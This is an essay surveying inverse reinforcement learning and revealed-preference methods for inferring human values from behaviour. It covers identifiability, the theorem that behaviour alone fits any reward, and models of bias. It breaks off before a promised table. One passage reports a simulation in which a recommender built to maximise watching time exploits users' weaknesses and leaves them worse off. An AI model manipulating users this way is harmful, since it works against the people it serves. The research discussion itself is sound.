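# Learning human values from behaviour that mixes several decision rules: what revealed-preference methods offer

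## Inferring what a person wants from what they choose

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. The function for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write one for cleaning a table, let alone for what a person values in life, so IRL uses records of people's behaviour to infer a reward function that would explain it.

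The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for AI systems to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans think the approach is promising but describe its pitfalls in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They point out that nobody observes human values directly, so a learner that predicts actions well can still be wrong about the values behind them.

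That mistake is easy to make because people choose in different ways. The same shopper may compare prices at one shelf and reach for the familiar brand at the next. Inferring what she wants means separating her lasting preferences from her rules of thumb and her errors. Economists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1930s under the name revealed preference, and their tools overlap a good deal with those of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

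### Working back from behaviour to reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the problem in a Markov decision process, which specifies the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of where each action leads. The task is to take the agent's policy, a full description of what it does in every state, assume that this policy is the best possible one, and find the reward function it maximises. Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of reward functions that fit. The set is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under that reward. They called this degeneracy and dealt with it by choosing, from the functions that fit, one that puts the observed policy as far ahead of other policies as possible. This choice is convenient, but it is not evidence of how strongly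 the agent cares.

Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, a point that *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces back to Russell in 1998. Data of a given kind *identify* an unknown if an unlimited supply of them would determine it, and *partially identify* it if they would only narrow it to a set of possible values.

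Real people also fail to take the best action every time. Much of the later work therefore replaces the perfect agent with a noisily rational one, who takes better options more often than worse ones. Call the set of options in one choice a menu. The probability that the person picks option a is proportional to exp(β·V(a)), or in full

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on the menu. V(a) is the value of the option under her reward function, including whatever follows from it in a task with many steps, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random. If two options differ in value by 1, she takes the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at β = 3. The formula goes by the names of Boltzmann, softmax and Luce, and for menus of two options by the name of Bradley-Terry. In this last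 form developers use it to turn people's comparisons of chatbot answers into a reward for training language models.

Errors that follow the formula reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another, because she errs less often when the gap in value between them is larger. Choices without errors would reveal only the order of her preferences. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind carry more information about the reward than unlimited noiseless ones. They add that many other kinds of noise lack this property, and that human demonstrations rarely follow the formula exactly.

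### The same question in economics

Paul Samuelson started the economists' version in 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she prefers the first. Economists represent her preferences with a utility function, which plays the role of the reward function in machine learning. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) gives the modern definition of rational data: a set of purchases is rational, relative to a class of utility functions, if at least one function in the class makes every purchase the best she could afford. Finding such a function is called rationalising the data. The most general test is nonparametric, which means it assumes no particular formula for utility. It checks whether the purchases satisfy the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which rules out certain cycles among them.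 Economists who work this way check whether any utility function fits before looking for a particular one. An IRL program usually skips that check and returns the best fit it can find, even if the fit is poor.

Another branch of economics sits closer still to IRL. In dynamic discrete choice, economists estimate the preferences of people who make a series of linked decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lay the two literatures side by side and find nearly the same mathematics in both. In the economists' account the person always takes the best option, but its value has two parts, one that the economist can model and a random shock that only the person sees. If the shocks follow what statisticians call a type 1 extreme value distribution, her choices look random from outside and their probabilities obey the softmax formula, with 1/β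 as the scale of the shocks. In IRL the randomness sits in the behaviour itself. Some versions treat it as error, and others give the agent a bonus for varying what it does. The versions with a bonus lead to the same choice formula as the economists' and to the same equation for the value of being in a state s,

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β·Q(s,a)),

where the sum runs over the actions a, and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

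In the economists' account, a driver who takes a slow road has a reason that nobody recorded, while in an account based on error, she has made a mistake. Which account one accepts matters a great deal for learning values, though it hardly matters for fitting data.

The two fields also share an identification problem. Choice probabilities reveal only differences in value, since log P(a) − log P(b) = β·(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)). Rawat and Rust give an example in which a person's reward for each action is defined as the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, whatever she does, and satisfies the equations. Economists deal with the problem by making assumptions, such as fixing the reward of one action in every state in advance. If they fix it wrongly, the model fits just as well, but its forecasts may fail when circumstances change.

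Economists want to know preferences in large part so they can make those forecasts. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that economists could not learn from past sales what a lower tax would do. A study that Rawat and Rust describe estimated car buyers' preferences under the old tax and then computed what buyers would do under other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

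The largest published real-world application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward function to 110 million trips by people navigating with the app. The function has 360 million parameters, most of them specific to a single road segment, and the software recommends the route with the highest total reward. The team compared it with a hand-tuned baseline that combined travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The share of recommendations that exactly matched the traveller's own route rose by a relative 15.9 per cent for cars and 24.1 per cent for mopeds and scooters. For cars worldwide, the share rose from about 43 per cent to just under 50 per cent.

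That is a real improvement in prediction, but it is less clear whether the 360 million numbers are preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, though the gate never closes. The fitted model corrected the error by giving the gated segment a large positive reward, which doesn't show that drivers like the gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences. They also got the best accuracy from a model that weighs all routes over the next ten steps and assumes the single best route after that. They suspect that people plan in a similar way, in detail for the next part of the route and roughly for the rest. If so, part of what the model captures is how people decide rather than which roads they prefer.

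### Three flats

A small example keeps preferences, rules and noise apart. A woman is looking for a flat, and three are available.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 5 |
| B | 540 | 7 |
| C | 580 | 9 |

A friend shows her two flats at a time. If the rents differ by more than 50, she takes the cheaper one, and otherwise she takes the better one. The rents of A and B differ by 40, so she takes B. The rents of B and C also differ by 40, so she takes C. The rents of A and C differ by 80, so she takes A.

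Suppose a woman always chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. A stable preference is one ranking of the options that holds across menus, presentations and times. Her choices do not reveal one, because no ranking can produce this cycle. She clearly follows a decision rule, which is a simple procedure for picking an option from a menu. Noise is whatever makes a choice vary when the menu and circumstances stay the same. Her choices contain none, because she picks the same option each time she is offered the same pair.

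A learner that assumes noisy rationality fits her three choices by finding the utilities a, b and c that make them most probable. In the three pairs, the scaled utility advantages of the flat she took are x = β(b − a), y = β(c − b) and z = β(a − c). The probability of all three choices is σ(x)·σ(y)·σ(z), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the softmax formula for two options. Each utility enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so x + y + z = 0. Because the logarithm of σ is concave, the product for a fixed total is largest when x, y and z are equal, and therefore all zero. The best fit gives all three flats the same utility and each of her choices a probability of one half. This result stays the same if she repeats every choice equally often.

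So the learner models a woman who always follows her rule as indifferent between the flats. It could equally model her as choosing at random, because β only multiplies the utilities and either one could make the product zero.

Uneven data make things worse. Suppose the friend shows her A against C twice as often as each of the other pairs, and her choices stay the same. The best fit now ranks A first, B second and C last, and predicts that she takes B over A 40 per cent of the time, when she always does.

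*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition behind this. A single scale of reward reproduces the choices exactly if and only if the log-odds of the pairwise choices sum to zero round every cycle of options. Practitioners fit the scale whether or not the condition holds, and when it fails, the fit can reverse the ranking that the person would reach by deliberating. Choices that meet the condition can also differ from what deliberation would favour, for example when they reflect a habitual liking for concise answers or familiar formats. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a richer model that can represent cycles and so predict choices like hers. Such a model would correctly predict her choices from all three menus but would not show which flat would suit her.

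The same confusion arises in choices made over time. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. They simulated a learner that assumes optimal behaviour plus softmax noise. After Alice had relaxed for six days, the learner assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, because a rational person who cared would have done it on the first day. When she finished it, the learner treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that Alice overweights the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

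### Which ambiguities matter

At least three accounts fit the woman's choices between flats. She may switch between two rules, one for similar rents and one for very different rents; perhaps she cares about quality, but a large difference in rent frightens her off. She may have a single rule that puts low rent first and quality second, and ignores rent differences of less than 50. Or the circle may be an accident, since someone who tosses a coin for each pair produces exactly this pattern one time in eight.

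Repeating the choices can show whether the circular pattern was an accident. If she makes each choice ten times and never varies, the probability of getting that result by tossing coins is less than one in a billion. Drawing a new ranking for each choice wouldn't explain it either. Any ranking is consistent with at most two of the three choices, so the proportions of times she takes B over A, C over B and A over C could add up to at most 2. Hers add up to 3. Real data are rarely this consistent. Regenwetter and colleagues (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, reexamined Amos Tversky's 1969 data on circular choices, along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals was lacking. Researchers should therefore check whether noise could explain a pattern of choices before attributing it to a decision rule.

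Repeating the choices cannot show whether she uses the two rules or the single threshold, because both accounts predict the same choice from every pair. Yet they lead to different advice. A helper should find her flat A if she wants low rent and overlooks small differences, but flat C if she wants quality and is scared by large differences.

Most of the ambiguities that IRL textbooks discuss are milder than this. Add ten to the utility of every flat, and neither her behaviour nor the right advice changes. Double every utility and halve β, and again nothing changes. Tasks with many steps allow a further adjustment called potential shaping, which pays the agent a bonus on entering a state and takes it back on leaving:

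R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the state that follows s, γ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future, and Φ is any function of the state that equals zero where the task ends. The added rewards cancel along the way, so the best policy does not change. Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

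A reward inferred in one setting may fail in another. Rawat and Rust imagine an autonomous car whose designers infer a reward from city driving without properly separating drivers' preferences from the way city traffic behaves. The car may drive well in the city but badly in the country. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Their proof assumes that the learner already knows how the person turns rewards into actions.

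In the flats example, the learner does not know the person's planner, the process, rational or not, that turns her reward function into a policy. If the learner's model of how she chooses is wrong, the model is misspecified. If nothing restricts the planner, a theorem shows that any reward function can fit her behaviour. To decide between A and C, the helper needs a normative assumption about which parts of her behaviour express her values and which are mistakes, which the helper cannot get from her behaviour. Rawat and Rust remark that relatively little work addresses how to infer the rewards of people who are only boundedly rational.

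We can still learn more from the same data by making a different assumption. If we replace the softmax model with a threshold rule whose threshold is unknown, her three choices no longer yield three equal utilities. They show that her threshold is at least 40 and below 80. This is a fact about how she chooses, but it does not settle which flat she wants. So for any method of learning values from mixed behaviour, we need to know what it observes, what it assumes about how people choose, and what it recovers.

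## The theorem that behaviour alone fits any reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a learner able to predict everything a person would do in any situation still cannot work out from this what she wants, if nothing restricts how she turns wants into actions. The proof takes two lines. Most of the paper, which was presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, addresses the obvious reply that a learner should prefer the simplest explanation.

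### Planners, rewards and the proof

The theorem uses a Markov decision process without a reward. A candidate reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p contains all of the person's skill, biases and rules of thumb, and p(R) is the policy it produces from R. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of pursuing them would behave exactly as this person does.

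**Theorem.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

**Proof.** Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it is, because it places no restriction on the planner. But unlike the ambiguities that IRL researchers usually discuss, this one can't be resolved by watching the person in more environments, because the learner already knows what she would do in all of them.

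### Three ways to explain the flats

Some compatible pairs fit perfectly and are useless. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate and describe three:

- The *indifferent planner* follows π regardless of reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The *greedy planner* takes whichever action pays most at once, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The *anti-greedy planner* takes whichever action pays least, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

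All three pairs fit the choices of the woman who chose between flats in a cycle. Each menu is a state, and the table shows the reward each pair assigns to the flats on that menu.

| Menu | She takes | Indifferent planner | Greedy planner | Anti-greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 1 | A 0, B −1 |
| B or C | C | B 0, C 0 | B 0, C 1 | B 0, C −1 |
| A or C | A | A 0, C 0 | A 1, C 0 | A −1, C 0 |

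A helper who accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to find her one flat rather than another. Under the greedy pair, she gets what she wants from every menu, so the helper should leave her alone. Under the anti-greedy pair, she fails to get what she wants every time, so the helper should give her the flat she turned down.

The greedy pair fits her choices only because the reward can depend on the menu. Flat A is worth 1 next to C and 0 next to B. Economists who test for a stable preference forbid this, and then no reward function can make a greedy or anti-greedy planner choose in a circle. Revealed-preference theory therefore allows her choices to refute the claim that she always gets what she wants.

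The theorem still applies, though. A planner that ignores its input is compatible with any ranking of the flats. And if her choices had followed a ranking, say C over B over A, an anti-greedy planner with the reverse ranking would have fitted them just as well as a greedy planner with the original. A test such as GARP can therefore show only that a person might be perfectly rational.

### How badly a helper could do

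Suppose the helper has to act anyway. Her *regret* is the most reward she could have earned under the person's true reward function, minus what she did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines with faulty reward signals. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which her regret is at least half the maximum possible for any policy and any reward function.

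The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m. If the helper's policy earns G under R, it earns −G under −R, where the best achievable total is −m. The regret is therefore M − G under R and G − m under −R. These add up to M − m, the greatest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half that amount.

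If one flat is worth 1 to the woman and the other −1, choosing the wrong one leaves her 2 worse off than choosing the right one. A helper who picks one flat outright risks that full loss of 2, while a helper who tosses a coin loses 1 on average, whichever flat the woman wants. When the helper knows nothing about her preference, no other method can guarantee a smaller average loss.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the bound with a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. Its designers could make it discount the shower reading and bake cakes instead, but nothing in the robot's data shows that the reading for cakes is the accurate one. The result does not surprise them, because they allowed any relation between true and observed reward. Their positive results all assume that only a limited number of states give false readings. The bound also concerns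 the worst case over every conceivable reward function, and real people's wants probably make up a small part of that space. A helper who knows which part can do much better, but she needs a source for that knowledge.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Many explanations fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. A learner could likewise prefer simple pairs of planners and rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

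A program that produces the simplest compatible pair can produce the policy π with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn π into a degenerate pair. The indifferent pair consists of a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and a reward of zero. The greedy pair consists of a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π would take, and a planner that loops over the actions to find the one with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair.

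The number of bits that "slightly" stands for depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if each of these conversions adds at most c bits to the shortest description, whichever pair it starts from. In such a language, all three degenerate pairs lie within c bits of the minimum.

They prove something similar about a planner-reward pair that looks much less silly. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so flipping both signs leaves behaviour unchanged. In one account, the flat-hunter wants quality but large rent differences scare her. With both signs flipped, she hates quality but reliably picks the flat she likes less, except when the rents differ by more than 50, in which case she takes the cheaper one. The complexities of the two accounts differ by at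 most c bits, yet a helper would choose flat C under one and flat A under the other.

These results are proved, but they establish less than the paper's title suggests, because pairs within c bits of the minimum can still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference means odds of about a thousand to one. If the sensible pair happened to be the shortest, the prior could favour it heavily over the degenerate pairs and its own mirror image.

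### The part that is a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. They call this an informal conjecture and give three arguments for it.

The first reason is that biases contain a lot of detail. In an experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what those people would pay for various goods. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. A sensible planner has to include its size for each good, and it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some participants in a study of choices between gambles changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. Any one decomposition has to take sides in such disagreements.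 Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of inferring what people want from their behaviour, without finding one.

All this makes it plausible that the sensible pair is complex. But human behaviour is complex too, so the pair's length matters only in comparison with the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The pair could be enormously long and still be the shortest such program. If a person's behaviour comes from something like wants combined with biases, a program that left these out might have to be longer.

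*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) states the claim in terms of information as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The pair (R, p) determines the policy π, so the inequality holds whenever someone who knows the policy is still unsure about the pair.

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (2021) gives an example in which a woman bids for milk or dark chocolate in an auction where honest bidding is the best strategy. She bids 10 euros more if the auctioneer has just mentioned the number 60, and 10 euros less if he has mentioned 0. She may prefer milk chocolate and be biased by the numbers, or she may prefer milk chocolate and also enjoy naming a price close to a number she has just heard. She may instead prefer dark chocolate but bid differently because the auctioneer describes the milk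 as "sweet" and the dark as "sour". Six such combinations of preferences and biases predict identical bids, and choosing among them takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, more bits of information.

The figure of 2.6 bits holds only if the six combinations start out equally likely, and a simplicity prior is meant to give them different probabilities. The example therefore shows, as the theorem already did, that behaviour alone can't identify the right combination, but it doesn't show that a simplicity prior would select the wrong one.

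Critics also say that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe together produce everything that happens, but so would an empty starting state and a single "law" that lists every event. That pair is degenerate too, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. One answer is that physicists can often settle for correct predictions, whereas a helper who wants to improve on a person's choices has to separate her wants from her mistakes. This explains why the split matters more for values, but it is no reason to think that the simplest split is wrong.

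Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help the learner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The indifferent planner does not use its reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy and its complexity stays near the minimum. Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the halves to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard pairs, but a learner could still use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others. In a note introducing a post by Armstrong on the same argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He takes the result as a hint, not a proof, that the complexity penalties used in machine learning would fail too.

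### Special languages, speech and the inside of the head

The simplicity argument fails in some programming languages. For example, a language could use the single character 0 for the sensible pair and a million characters for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and also that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Their condition excludes such a language, but the only test of a "reasonable" c is whether it seems intuitively small. Still, whoever designs such a language must already know the sensible pair, so the answer comes from the designer rather than from the behaviour.

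Asking people what they want does not solve the problem, because speaking is one more action in this framework. The flat-hunter could say that she cares about quality and that big rent differences frighten her, but a policy that covers everything she does also covers what she says, and the indifferent planner reproduces her words along with her choices. To use her words as evidence about her wants, the helper has to assume something about how wants lead to speech, namely that such statements are usually sincere and that she knows what she wants. Most of us would grant that, within limits.

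Seeing how a person reaches decisions internally would give the learner a different kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a full house at poker. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely hand, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, in which case she estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both algorithms lead to the same call, but anyone who could read the one she used, with its variables properly named, could tell what she wants.

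*Learning human preferences* separates knowing an agent's algorithm from knowing what its parts mean. Even with a brain's whole wiring diagram, a researcher has to decide which module to label "preferences" and which "beliefs", and the diagram often still works with the labels swapped. The simplest labelling reduces preferences and beliefs to wires and calls everything else the "action selector", which again gives the indifferent planner. Requiring, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs would narrow the choice.

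Armstrong gives an even simpler example, an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to press a second button instead. The agent might prefer the first button, in which case the switch overrides its preference, or it might prefer the second, in which case the switch frees it to act on that preference. The switch might also change which button it prefers. Knowing the algorithm is not enough to tell which of these is true. But a human brain has far more structure, so we may learn little from this example about what neuroscientists could find there.

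### How people manage it

People can often tell what others want, which may be the best reason to doubt that the problem is as bad as it sounds. A reader raised this point under Armstrong's post. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These normative assumptions cover which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They would also explain why the sensible decomposition seems simple to us even though it is hard to write as a program.

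Gorman and Armstrong give as one example of a normative assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions rank a person's wants, for instance by putting her moral values above her tastes in food. Gorman and Armstrong compare value learning to a task in which a machine needs some labelled examples before it can interpret the rest of its data, with normative assumptions as the labels. They think that writing a complete list of these assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex.

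Another reader of Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious labels would be enough. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he argued that this observation, read in the ordinary way, rules out the anti-rational account of him along with many other accounts. Armstrong replied that vast numbers of wrong reward functions would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that anyone who excluded them all would in effect have written the right one by hand. They agreed that the learner needs assumptions but disagreed about how many, and neither gave a number. Settling that would take experiments with particular assumptions and data.

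Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's observation that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Behaviour is the "is" in their version, and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, since what a woman wants is arguably a fact about her. It fits better at the next step, when the helper decides which of her tendencies to serve and which to correct. They also put the point in terms of probability. To calculate how likely a policy is under a given reward function, a learner has to average over planners,

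P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

and it cannot do this without a prior P(p) over planners. Behaviour can update that prior but cannot supply it.

Quite modest assumptions can make behaviour much more informative about values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues, against the common view, that human values are not irreducibly complex, because many of them are means to others. If Miriam gets a flu shot, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. The inference relies on one restriction on the planner, that people choose sensible means to their ends, so it is consistent with the theorem.

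In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out exactly, for one family of cases, how an observer's assumptions determine what can be learned. They consider someone who is still discovering what she likes, such as a viewer trying out different kinds of film. If the observer assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can learn which option is best for her by always predicting the one she chose last. The total loss from these predictions exceeds her own total regret by at most a constant. Under this assumption, no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her reward function, however long the observer watches. If the observer instead assumes that her choices settle into the softmax pattern, the observer can approach the whole function, once its overall level is fixed, by counting how often she takes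 each option.

### Is it safe to learn the biases first?

Given a person's planner and her policy, a learner could often work out her reward function, which suggests studying human irrationality first and deducing values afterwards. Gorman and Armstrong think this is the more dangerous order, because a system that has learned people's weaknesses but not their values can exploit them and cannot give them anything in return.

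They illustrate this with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five numbers describe how well a video suits the user's preferences, and another five describe how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on her. The better the video does on either set, the more likely she is to watch to the end. She benefits only from a match with her preferences, and a video that suits them badly leaves her worse off than what she would otherwise have done with the time.

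A system that had full information about its users and was designed to keep them watching got them to finish about 77 per cent of the videos, but left them worse off than if they had not watched, with an average reward of about −2.4. A system that always chose the video the user would like best got them to finish about 46 per cent, with an average reward of about +3. Among the systems designed to maximise watching time, the one that started with information only about users' preferences did the least harm at first, and the one that started with information only about their weaknesses did the most. For both, the average reward moved towards −2.4 as they gained the rest of the information.

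Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for an AI to learn values directly. Their simulation gives this limited support, because they built it so that exploiting weaknesses never benefits the user and preferences are entirely separate from weaknesses. In the flats example the two are mixed, and the whole difficulty is telling them apart. The drift is the more useful finding, because knowing what people like did not keep a system harmless when its own goal was something else.

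### Limits that remain when the planner is known

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks how far an observer can predict what an AI system will do in a new setting. The observer has much of what the learner in the theorem lacks. The system maximises expected utility, the observer can see that utility, and the system's internal model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the observed setting. Only the rest of the internal model is hidden from the observer.

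In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer knows how each affects patients' health and blood pressure. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different internal models would fit everything the observer has seen but lead the AI to recommend opposite treatments for these new patients. With utility between 0 and 1, the AI's estimate of how much better one treatment is than the other could in principle be anything from −1 to 1, but Bellot and colleagues show that the data narrow it to between −0.4 and 0.8.

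In other cases the range excludes zero, and the observer can be certain that the system will not take a particular decision. Watching the system in more settings can narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that the new setting is different, and not how, past behaviour rules nothing out. The observer also cannot tell from behaviour whether a system's internal model represents its decisions as fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. The observer can put upper and lower limits on harm, in the sense of leaving someone worse off than another decision would have.

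This is partial identification, and it shows how much each assumption narrows the range. Suppose the medical AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If the two notions agree at least 90 per cent of the time when the measured one indicates health, the range widens only to between −0.64 and 0.82. Without any assumption about how they are related, the range returns to −1 to 1.

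## Simulated agents with known biases: IRL with a model of error

Researchers cannot separate wants from mistakes in behaviour without an assumption about the planner, so many in machine learning make one. They specify how a person might go wrong, for example by giving in to temptation, and infer the preferences that best explain her behaviour given those mistakes. They mostly test the idea on simulated people, whose reward functions they have programmed, so that they can check whether the learner recovers them.

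### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) simulates people walking to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One walker takes the shortest route to the café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Her route is a poor plan whatever she prefers, because she never reaches the café and the other doughnut shop was closer. Another walker takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shops, and eats at the café.

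Both walks make sense if people discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward by 1 + k·d, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now. Seen from a month away, $110 on day 31 (worth $3.44) beats $100 on day 30 (worth $3.23), so the same person plans to wait, but she changes her mind when day 30 comes. A *naive* planner does not foresee this change and takes the route past the doughnut shop expecting to resist, while a *sophisticated* planner foresees it and takes the detour.

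In the simulation, the expected utility of action a in state s at delay d is

EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a)/(1 + k·d) + E[EU(s′,a′,d+1)],

where U is the utility received at once, a′ is her next action and E averages over what may happen. The naive planner predicts a′ as if she would still be looking at it from a distance, with delay d + 1. The sophisticated planner predicts it with delay 0, which is how she will really see it when she gets there. Both choose by the softmax formula. Walkers can also hold false beliefs, for example that the noodle shop is open when it is closed.

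The learner is given only the walks. It starts with a grid of possible values for utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner, treats every combination as equally likely, and then weights each by how probable it makes the observed steps. From the walk that ends in the doughnut shop, it infers that the walker is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than doughnuts, because she set off towards it, but not much more, because she gave in to the doughnuts.

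With this kind of reasoning, a learner can infer that someone prefers the option she chose less often. In one test, a walker eats doughnuts on two days and takes the detour to the café on a third. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A learner that allows only for noise infers that she prefers doughnuts, and can explain the detour only as a random error.

When Evans and colleagues showed the same three lunches to 50 people, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, which is close to the learner's figure but also to an even split. A separate experiment gives better support. In it, 120 people saw earlier lunches at which the walker had chosen the café, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two walks. Without the earlier lunches, people more often wrote that the walker did not know which shops were open,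 or liked one doughnut branch better than the other. The learner also ranked those explanations above temptation.

Human judges rely on shared assumptions about what people want, so their agreement with the learner shows that it has captured some of these assumptions, not that the assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement. Their method separates preference from error by giving the learner a short list of errors to consider and by counting a meal's undiscounted value as what the walker really wants. It also assumes that her type of planner stays the same across lunches. A single formula can make her behave differently near a doughnut shop and far from one, but if she followed different rules on different days, the learner would have to treat the difference as noise.

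### Learning the mistakes instead of listing them

A list of known errors can leave out the one that explains a person's behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that models only impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

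They therefore tried to learn the planner from data. The impossibility theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so they assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone is not enough, because someone who maximises R behaves exactly like someone who minimises −R. They added one of two further assumptions, either that the learner knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

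Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once the network has learned how a person plans, the learner can keep it fixed and adjust the reward function until the policy matches her behaviour. When some rewards were known, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When none were known, they first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

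The simulated agents moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly, and others were naive, sophisticated, shortsighted, overconfident or too cautious. Each type also had a noisy version, for 12 types in all. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would earn for them by following the inferred reward function.

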